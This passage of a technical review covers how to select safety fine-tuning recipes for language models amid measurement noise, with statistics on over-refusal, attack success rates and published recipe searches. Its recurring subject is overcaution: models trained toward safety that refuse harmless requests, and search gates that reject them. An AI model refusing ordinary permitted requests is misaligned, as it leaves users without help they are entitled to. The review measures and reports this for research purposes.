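The paper places the best range at 40–50% and recommends 40%. Over-refusal falls until the 50% mixture and then rises, but the rise is only two more refusals in 34, which is weak evidence of a turning point. On the paper's combined score, the 30% and 60% mixtures both do slightly better than the 50% one. One more refusal of a harmful request would have raised the 50% mixture's score from 90.7 to 93.9, the highest of any mixture.

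The fall between the 10% and 50% mixtures is probably real, since their intervals barely touch. The data don't show a clear difference among the mixtures from 30% to 60%. Menezes and colleagues call the scan exploratory, note that each mixture had only one training run, and recommend 150 to 300 prompts per category before anyone relies on the turning point. Even with 300 prompts, the intervals for measured rates of 6% and 12% would overlap, running from 3.8% to 9.3% and from 8.8% to 16.2%.

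### The same recipe, trained twice

A Wilson interval accounts only for the random choice of test prompts. Training is also random, for example in the order of the examples. A number called the *seed* controls this randomness, so two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce different models.

Zbib and colleagues repeated the best mixture for each of their five models with two more seeds. Over-refusal varied little, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.57 points. For refusal of harmful prompts, the standard deviations were 0.41 to 1.10 points, enough to affect whether a model near their 90% threshold met it. Four models met the threshold in all three runs, but Fanar passed the first run and failed one of the two repeats, averaging 89.95%. A developer who ran only one seed could therefore have kept or discarded Fanar's recipe depending on the seed. The mean is probably slightly too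 high, because it includes the run used to select the recipe.

The differences can be much larger. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same everyday instructions with the same settings, had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

The model's answers vary as well. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that at temperature 1, which makes word choice fairly random, 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, were refused with some sampling seeds but not others. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of prompts still got inconsistent results. Asking each prompt several times averages out this variation, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only 16 prompts.

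A developer doesn't have enough compute to train every recipe three times, and only needs to repeat the finalist. In the 27-recipe search with saved models, two more full runs of the single finalist would add 54 units of compute to the original 81. That is a lot for one recipe, but it is justified because the developer intends to use that recipe.

### What happened to apparent improvements on new prompts

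In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) report how safety candidates performed after selection, which few studies do. They tuned a safety instruction in the prompt of a small Gemma model rather than a training recipe, but the selection problem is the same. They split 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into three sets of 100: one for tuning, one for choosing candidates and one for a final test.

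One of their four tuning methods produced no candidate that improved on the original instruction in both respects, so they took the ten that came closest. Each of these added at most 1.5 points of over-refusal on the selection set. On the final test, they added between 1.05 and 1.89 points. None of these increases was statistically significant, and the overshoot is small, but not every candidate stayed within the 1.5-point limit on new prompts.

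The other three methods produced candidates that seemed to reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. For two of them, 10 of 11 candidates did so again on the final test. For the third, only 31 of 65 did. That is about what we would expect if all 65 truly reduced harmful compliance but had no effect on over-refusal, since half would then show lower over-refusal by chance. Many of the 65 came from the same tuning runs, though, so they are not independent trials. Over-refusal was 0.82 points lower for the winner from that group, with an interval from 9.58 points lower to 7.94 points higher.

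### Dropping a recipe only on clear evidence

On an early rung, a developer can allow for noise by dropping a recipe only when its whole confidence interval lies beyond the cap. For example, if the cap on refusals of harmless prompts is 25% and a model refuses 33 of 100, the recipe stays because the interval runs from 24.6% to 42.7%. With 34 refusals, the lower end rises to 25.5% and the developer drops the recipe.

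This rule makes small tests quite useful for the main purpose of the screen. Under it, a recipe tested on 34 harmless prompts breaks the 25% cap once it refuses 14. The blanket refuser A would refuse about 32, so the screen would almost certainly eliminate it. It would also eliminate B, which has a true rate of 48%, in about five cases out of six. The same 34 prompts can hardly separate C from D. A first rung should therefore use a small test to remove the obvious refusers and leave the fine ranking for later.

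If more recipes remain than there are places available, testing the borderline ones on more prompts is better than relying on their current ranking. The models are already trained, so the extra prompts take far less compute than another training run.

Comparisons between two recipes become much sharper when both answer the same prompts. McNemar's test ignores every prompt on which the two models agree and looks only at the rest. If the recipes are equally good, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss. Suppose C refuses 22 of 100 harmless prompts and D refuses 12:

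| Prompts that both refuse | Only C refuses | Only D refuses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 16 | 6 | 0.05 |

The *p-value* is the chance of a split at least this uneven if neither recipe is better. Both rows have the same rates, but the first gives far stronger evidence because every disagreement in it favours D.

Pairing can also reveal differences that overall refusal rates don't show. In the final test of Manacá, version 4 and its rival Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but they had no refusals in common. A developer choosing between them should read all 34 refusals, because one model may be refusing medical questions while the other refuses jokes.

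Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive. Menezes and colleagues compared version 4 with four rivals and used Holm's correction, which tests the smallest p-value against a quarter of the usual threshold, the next smallest against a third, and so on. Only one of the four differences in over-refusal was significant. With 27 recipes there are 351 possible pairs, so it makes sense to compare each recipe only with the current leader.

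### Noise-aware Bayesian optimisation

Expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) treats measured results as exact, so one lucky result can make good candidates look worthless. Suppose a tenth recipe scores 0% harmful compliance and 12% over-refusal on a small test. That result dominates a candidate that would achieve 7% and 14%, so the candidate's expected improvement is zero. If the tenth recipe is actually no better than D, the candidate would add 16 units of hypervolume, measured relative to the reference point (20, 25).

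Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, correct this by averaging over what the true front might be. Their method, NEHVI, draws many possible sets of true results for the recipes already tried, finds the front in each set, and calculates the improvement over each front:

NEHVI(x) = average of EHVI(x, P) over the possible true fronts P.

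If the surrogate gives the tenth recipe a 50% chance of being as good as it looked and a 50% chance of being only as good as D, the candidate's score is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, and the candidate stays in contention.

In a synthetic test by Daulton and colleagues, with noise equal to 5% of each objective's range, ordinary EHVI concentrated its trials around results that were good by chance and found a clumped front, while NEHVI found an evenly spread one. Replacing each measured result with the surrogate's average prediction did not prevent the clumping. Daulton and colleagues found a substantial benefit from modelling the noise, whereas earlier researchers had found little. The noise level in their test is realistic for a safety screen, since a measured over-refusal rate has a standard deviation of 5.6 points when the true rate is 12% and the screen uses 34 prompts.

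The surrogate requires an estimate of the noise in each result. The simple formula p(1 − p)/n gives a variance of zero for a recipe with no failures in 16 prompts, so the software treats a very uncertain result as exact. Adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes before calculating the variance is a crude but adequate fix.

### Fresh prompts and a guaranteed error rate

On early rungs, a recipe stays unless it clearly breaks a cap, but on the last rung the developer should deploy a model only if it clearly meets every cap. Checking this takes prompts that played no part in the selection, because luck has inflated the scores used to pick the winners. If the developer then uses the new prompts to choose again, those prompts have become part of the selection and can't be used to confirm the new choice.

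Setting prompts aside for the final choice can make the results worse. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment with 118 datasets in which holding out a separate set had this effect, whereas choosing by the surrogate's average prediction helped. The held-out examples probably left less data for everything else. Safety prompts are easier to spare because the models don't train on them.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, review procedures that limit the chance of accepting anything that breaks a cap. They note that successive halving and Hyperband offer no such guarantee, so the test has to come after the search. One procedure, Pareto testing, suits a safety screen well:

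1. Set the caps and the acceptable chance of error, δ. Here the caps are 20% on harmful compliance and 25% on over-refusal, and δ is 10%.
2. Using only the old results, keep the recipes on the front and order them from most to least likely to meet both caps.
3. Test the first recipe on n fresh prompts of each kind. For each cap, calculate p = exp(−2n × (cap − measured rate)²), or p = 1 if the measured rate is above the cap.
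4. Take the larger of the two p-values.
5. If it is at most δ, accept the recipe and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
6. Choose freely among the accepted recipes, for instance the most helpful.

Each p-value in step 3 is an upper bound on the chance of measuring a rate this low if the true rate were above the cap. Suppose the invented recipes measure exactly their true rates on 200 fresh prompts of each kind:

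| Order | Recipe | p, harmful compliance | p, over-refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.008 | 0.001 | accepted |
| 2 | E | 0.53 | under 0.001 | stop |
| 3 | C | – | – | not tested |

E's 16% harmful compliance is below the 20% cap, but not by enough to be sure with 200 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, its p-value falls to 0.04 and the procedure accepts it, then stops at C, whose p-value is 0.17. The formula in step 3 is also conservative. For yes-or-no outcomes, Farzaneh and Simeone recommend exact binomial probabilities, which give E a p-value of about 0.09 with 200 prompts, just low enough to pass.

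Taking the larger p-value is safe because a bad recipe exceeds at least one cap, and the p-value for that cap will rarely be small. Stopping at the first failure keeps the overall error at δ. The procedure can accept a bad recipe only if the first bad one on the list passes, and that happens at most 10% of the time, however long the list is. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of recipes instead. With 27 recipes, the threshold would be 0.0037, and even D would fail.

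A blanket refuser can pass only if its measured over-refusal falls below the cap, which is almost impossible when the true rate is 95%. But if it came first on the list, the procedure would stop there and accept nothing, so the order in step 2 must not depend on harmful compliance alone.

Helpfulness is tested with a third p-value. The requirement might be that the model's answers beat the original model's at least 45% of the time. If D's answers win half of 200 comparisons, the p-value is 0.37, so 200 comparisons are too few. The same win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would give 0.02.

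Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the benefit with an image classifier with 12 possible settings and an error limit of 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the setting with the lowest measured error broke the limit in 53% of cases, while testing first broke it in 3%. In a wireless scheduler with limits on two kinds of delay, guaranteeing only one limit broke the other in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which limit was guaranteed, while Pareto testing kept both within the permitted error rate. The search before testing also affects how many settings there are to accept. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) concentrates its trials on the part of the front near the limits, which gave tighter and more stable results than searches that spread their trials arbitrarily.

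The guarantee holds only if the fresh prompts resemble the requests the model will get in use, the judge's labels are right, and the developer fixes the number of prompts in advance. Adding prompts until the result looks good enough breaks the guarantee, although Farzaneh and Simeone describe sequential tests that allow it.

Their review also covers settings that a developer can change without retraining, so each candidate is one fixed model. For a safety recipe, the test result therefore applies to the trained model, not to the recipe. If the developer trains the recipe again with a new seed or slightly more data, the new model needs its own test on prompts that nobody has used yet.

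## What searches over real safety recipes have found

A few teams have searched over real safety recipes while measuring over-refusal. They worked through grids of settings, or let a language-model agent read the earlier results and propose the next recipe. None used successive halving or a surrogate model.

### Five rounds of MOSAIC

Dou and Yang (2026), in *MOSAIC*, searched for the best way to divide a fixed training budget among three kinds of data: multi-turn conversations that teach safety, harmless requests that look risky, and instructions with checkable constraints such as a length limit. Each kind has its own test (XGuard, OrBench and IFEval, in that order), which scores responses from 1 to 5, with higher being better. OrBench gives different scores to a refusal, an evasive answer and a helpful one, so a model can't do well on it by dodging questions politely. A round works like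 this:

1. The agent chooses a mixture, and the software samples 1 million tokens of data from it.
2. The software fine-tunes an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always starting from the original model and keeping every other setting fixed.
3. Yes-or-no checks on each response, such as whether it leaked step-by-step instructions, determine its score.
4. The software groups the test prompts into slices, such as high-pressure attacks, and records each slice's average score, failure rate and most common faults.
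5. The agent reads these failure profiles and the earlier results. It then proposes new shares for the three datasets, new weights within each dataset and the kinds of failure to prioritise.

| Round | XGuard | OrBench | IFEval | Safety / lookalike / instruction data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 | – |
| 0 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 1 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 40 / 40 / 20 |
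| 2 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 | 35 / 45 / 20 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 | 35 / 45 / 20 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 | 35 / 45 / 20 |

Putting half the budget into safety data improved the safety score by 0.47 but worsened the over-refusal score by a full point. The agent then moved some of the budget from safety data to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and all three scores rose, including safety. Round 1 dominates round 0, and round 2 dominates both, so the first two recipes were worse overall, rather than different trade-offs between the scores.

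The front consists of rounds 2 and 4 and the untouched base model, which is included because no trained model matched it on OrBench. A ranking rule that favours extremes would therefore keep the base model, even though it has the worst safety score in the table.

Rounds 2, 3 and 4 used the same shares of the three datasets but got different results. Dou and Yang attribute this to the weights within each dataset. Round 3, for example, focused most on OrBench failures and did worse than round 2 on all three tests. They may be right, but they report no repeat runs, so different seeds might explain the gaps equally well. Some gaps are also tiny. If each test has 300 prompts, as the averages suggest, round 2's lead over round 4 on IFEval equals about four prompts moving from the lowest score to the highest. Without that lead, round 4 would dominate round 2.

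### The random mixture that looked safer

The internal tests for over-refusal and instruction following come from the same pipeline as the training data, so Dou and Yang also ran the round 4 model on independent tests. They compared it with the base model and with a model trained on one random mixture of 1 million tokens. In the table, lower is better for attack success and over-refusal, and higher is better for the last three tests.

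| Test (%) | Base model | Random mixture | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, X-Teaming | 76.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Attack success, ActorAttack | 51.0 | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| Attack success, Crescendo | 91.0 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 7.2 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Over-refusal, OKTest | 4.0 | 26.7 | 5.3 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 4.7 | 17.7 | 4.3 |
| Over-refusal, PHTest | 11.0 | 36.3 | 9.3 |
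| General knowledge, MMLU | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| School maths, GSM8K | 81.7 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| Instruction following, IFEval | 74.7 | 47.3 | 78.2 |

The random mixture beat round 4 on all three attacks, so a screen that measured only safety would select it. But the model trained on it refused at least two and a half times as many harmless requests as the base model on every suite, and its IFEval score fell by 27 points.

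Measuring over-refusal as well might not have changed the choice. Averaged over the suites, the random mixture has 13.2% harmful compliance and 24.7% over-refusal, compared with 34.7% and 6.0% for round 4. It scores better on an equally weighted sum of the two rates and on the harmonic mean of one minus each rate (0.81 versus 0.77). With the caps of 20% and 25% from the invented example, it would pass and round 4 would fail. Only the IFEval score shows how much damage the random mixture did, so a screen would need a minimum helpfulness score to reject it.

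Some developers would reject round 4 too. Crescendo still succeeded in 63% of attempts, although the model had scored 4.67 out of 5 on the internal safety test. That success rate is far too high for a model that anonymous attackers can reach, even if the model rarely refuses harmless requests.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the agent searches well. Dou and Yang compare the safest of five recipes with a single random mixture, whose composition they don't give. Safety examples make up 79% of their training pool, so a random draw from the whole pool would be mostly safety data and would probably cause heavy over-refusal. A fairer baseline would be the best of five random mixtures, selected by the same internal tests. Dou and Yang leave random search, rule-based proposals and Bayesian optimisation to future work.

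### The sweeps behind LIS

Li and colleagues ran two sweeps while developing LIS, their 2,400-example dataset. The first tested training settings on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with safe responses, combining six learning rates, three numbers of passes through the data and six batch sizes. They tested all 108 resulting settings for unsafe answers but only 60 for over-refusal. The other 48 include every run at the two highest learning rates, where a refusal-heavy recipe may well do the most damage.

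Their final ranking used only the 60 settings with both measurements, which at least prevented a model that refused heavily from winning because a measurement was missing. The best of these had the lowest learning rate on the grid, 0.000001, so an even lower one might have done better.

To save money, the sweep detected refusals by matching phrases. Li and colleagues chose training data whose responses often open with a stock refusal, which makes this more reliable. However, LIS teaches a model to answer the harmless part of a request and decline the rest, so the best settings for the sweep's data may not suit LIS. The final LIS runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

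The second sweep varied the amounts of safety data and harmless lookalikes. Li and colleagues first trained on safety data alone, in seven amounts from 600 to 1,800 examples, and then tried 15 mixtures. These are some of the results:

| Safety examples | Harmless lookalikes | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 1.85 | 11.4 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| 1,800 | 0 | 0.70 | 12.2 |
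| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05 | 1.6 |

Adding 1,200 lookalikes to 1,200 safety examples cut refusals from 60 to 7 out of 500 harmless prompts, while unsafe answers rose from 17 to 22 out of 2,000 harmful ones. The lookalikes were well worth adding, but the best number of examples is much less certain. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 of each, but the counts for 1,400 of each differ by only one response on each test. Two of the safety-only recipes remain on the Pareto front because their unsafe rates are slightly lower than those of any mixture.

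The over-refusal prompts in this sweep came from the same rewriting process as the lookalikes in the training data, so the 1.4% understates over-refusal. On five outside benchmarks, the finished Llama model refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of harmless prompts. LIS still halved over-refusal there compared with safety data alone, but the benefit was smaller than on the validation prompts and the loss in safety was larger.

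Neither sweep measured helpfulness. In a later check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on LIS lowered scores on MMLU and two maths tests by 1.5 to 2.1 points and slightly raised the score on a science test.

### A search with caps

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) came closest to a search with caps set in advance. Its targets were a safety failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few overcautious answers to harmless prompts as possible. An agent adjusted the training settings and the data mixture over 30 rounds. It worked on three problems in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: excessive agreement with users, political bias, and jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks.

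Their random baseline was stronger than the one in MOSAIC. It covered five mixtures, in which 10% to 90% of the generated examples were harmful, and used training settings the researchers had tuned by hand. They also tested the best recipes on kinds of prompts not seen in training. On these prompts, the agent's recipe for excessive agreement had 5.3% safety failures and 1.1% overcautious answers, so it narrowly missed the 5% target.

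The experiment also shows that a recipe tuned for one model may be useless for another. When Zhang and colleagues applied the hand-tuned Qwen settings to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by filling 85% of the Llama mixture with ordinary training data, but that left little room for safety data, and safety improved only slightly.

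### Safety and helpfulness on one line

LIS seems to avoid much of the conflict between safety and over-refusal. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a much more persistent trade-off in models that act through tools. Most requests in this study are legitimate, and the danger comes from the model acting carelessly. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how large. A Qwen model guessed a dose and entered it in the records. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount.

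A judge gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Refusing outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, but gathering the missing information and then acting can get 3 for both, so the scoring itself does not force a trade-off between them.

Plaut collected attempts by 27 models at 144 tasks and used them to train four models with DPO. In some runs, the preferred attempt in each pair was the safer one. In others, it was the more helpful one or the one with the higher average of the two scores. Other runs trained on safety and helpfulness one after the other. Across all these recipes, changes in safety and helpfulness fell along a single downward line that accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). No recipe was a clear Pareto improvement, and the results of training on both scores at once fell on the same line.

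The order of training affected where a model ended up on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Training for safety first and then helpfulness preserved 84% of the safety gain, but the reverse order erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

Plaut suggests that the combined training may have failed for lack of data, since it had 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the judge, while the single-objective sets had over 10,000 each. The selection rule may be another reason. The preferred attempt's average score had to be at least 2 points higher than the rejected one's, and the maximum is 3, so a rejected attempt could average at most 1. But an outright refusal typically averages 1.5, and a reckless attempt that completes the task averages 1.5 to 2, so either would hardly ever have been the rejected attempt in the combined data. Requiring the preferred attempt to be at least as good on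 both scores, and clearly better on one, would have allowed both kinds of bad example.

### When a search shifts the front

Some changes to a recipe only trade one failure for another, while others improve the available trade-offs. Plaut's recipes changed which score to favour, in what order and how strongly, and the models moved along the existing trade-off line. Li and colleagues added examples that show a model the boundary between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and over-refusal fell sharply with little loss of safety on the validation prompts. Once the lookalikes were in the mixture, changing the ratio of safety examples to lookalikes mostly traded one failure for the other. Cutting the safety examples from 1,400 to 1,000 while keeping 1,400 lookalikes lowered over-refusal from 1.6% to 1.0% but raised unsafe answers from 1.05% to 1.50%.

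The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the data caused their different results. One used supervised fine-tuning on chat requests, and the other used DPO on tool use. Plaut's data also contained attempts that were both safe and helpful, so good examples alone are evidently not enough. Training probably has to contrast good examples with both kinds of failure.

A developer can check for a real shift by testing whether a new recipe dominates one from the old front by more than the noise on fresh prompts. A rise in hypervolume isn't enough evidence, because a recipe that only fills a gap between two old ones also raises it. If several rounds in a row produce only gap-filling recipes, trying new kinds of training data is probably a better use of compute than trying more settings.

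### How automated researchers protected helpfulness

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents more freedom than the other searches did. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented whole training methods, wrote the code and trained small models for about 30 minutes per attempt. They worked on ten problems, such as deception and jailbreaks, each with three to five safety benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

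That score includes only safety benchmarks, so it can't detect a loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues therefore added a gate that rejected a model if its 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, the intervals were wide, and the gate let through drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for the reported method on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five. The paper says that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong.

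The best evidence on refusals comes from two larger searches, each with 12 agents working for a week. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and an AI judge rated the models in simulated conversations designed to provoke that behaviour. The checks included one that rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original did, and another that rejected models that produced gibberish, which the judge would otherwise have rated harmless.

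| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected by any gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among accepted models | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Best score among rejected models | 48.02 | 54.42 |

Every model that scored above the accepted winner in either search failed the over-refusal gate. Without that gate, both searches would have chosen a model that refused more harmless requests. The top rejected GLM model averaged 1.87 on an over-refusal scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.01 for the original model, so the models that failed the gate did not necessarily refuse everything. But the judge rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations, and a separate set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones might have shown a larger difference.

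Both winners passed narrowly. The gate for the 72-billion-parameter model rejected any candidate whose interval started above 1.005, and the winner's started at 1.004. A search that ranks candidates on safety tends to pick ones close to the gate's limit, so the winner still needs a stricter final test on fresh prompts.

Chen and colleagues also ran searches on Phi-4-mini, a small model, with each team of agents optimising for a single benchmark of harmful requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the over-refusal gate achieved 80.1% of the possible safety improvement, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The winning methods that passed the gate showed almost no average improvement on other refusal benchmarks, so searching on one benchmark risks finding a recipe that works only on that benchmark.

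### What nobody has tested

There seems to be no published study that applies multi-objective successive halving or multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation to safety post-training. The searches with the most direct evidence used neither:

| Search | What it varied | How it chose recipes | Used reduced trials to drop recipes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and Yang | data mixture | one agent | no |
| Li and colleagues | training settings, then data ratio | grids | no |
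| Zhang and colleagues | training settings and data mixture | one agent | no |
| Chen and colleagues | whole training method | teams of agents | partly: small models first, then larger ones for the leading methods |

The last row is a limited test of fidelity. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging for screening on small models. But the researchers retested only those methods, so the results don't show whether all the candidates would rank in the same order on a larger model.

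Related work has applied the missing methods to other problems. *SafeTune* (2026) uses NSGA-II to make answers less harmful while keeping them relevant, but it varies the system prompt and settings such as temperature, not the model's weights. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) includes safety among four objectives when tuning systems built around language models. *MoMHa* (2026) searches over an agent's harness (the prompts and code around the model) and measures hypervolume over accuracy, safety and token use. A search for accuracy alone reached a hypervolume of 0.362, which was 0.119 lower than the multi-objective search.

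Some studies do change the weights, but for other purposes. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) explores trade-offs between capabilities when combining existing models. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) chooses the data mixture, model size and training length for each trial. A safety screen would need this multi-fidelity approach, but the paper addresses language-model training in general.

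The argument against crowding distance is therefore based on how the rule is calculated, and the argument for a longer first rung is based on training curves from individual recipes. Nobody has shown how often successive halving would promote a real safety recipe that produces blanket refusals, or whether a surrogate would find better recipes than an agent or random search with the same compute.

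A team could find out by training 27 recipes and testing their saved checkpoints. Dou and Yang's five rounds took about 2.2 hours on four graphics cards, so 27 recipes, each the size of one round, would take about 12 hours, plus testing time. The set should include a few refusal-only recipes. If the team stored all three measurements for every checkpoint, it could replay each halving rule on the same data and count how often the rule promotes a model that ends up refusing nearly everything. It could also test a surrogate by using it to choose among the 27 stored recipes. Training two more seeds per recipe would bring the total to about 36 hours and show how much of the ranking is due to chance.
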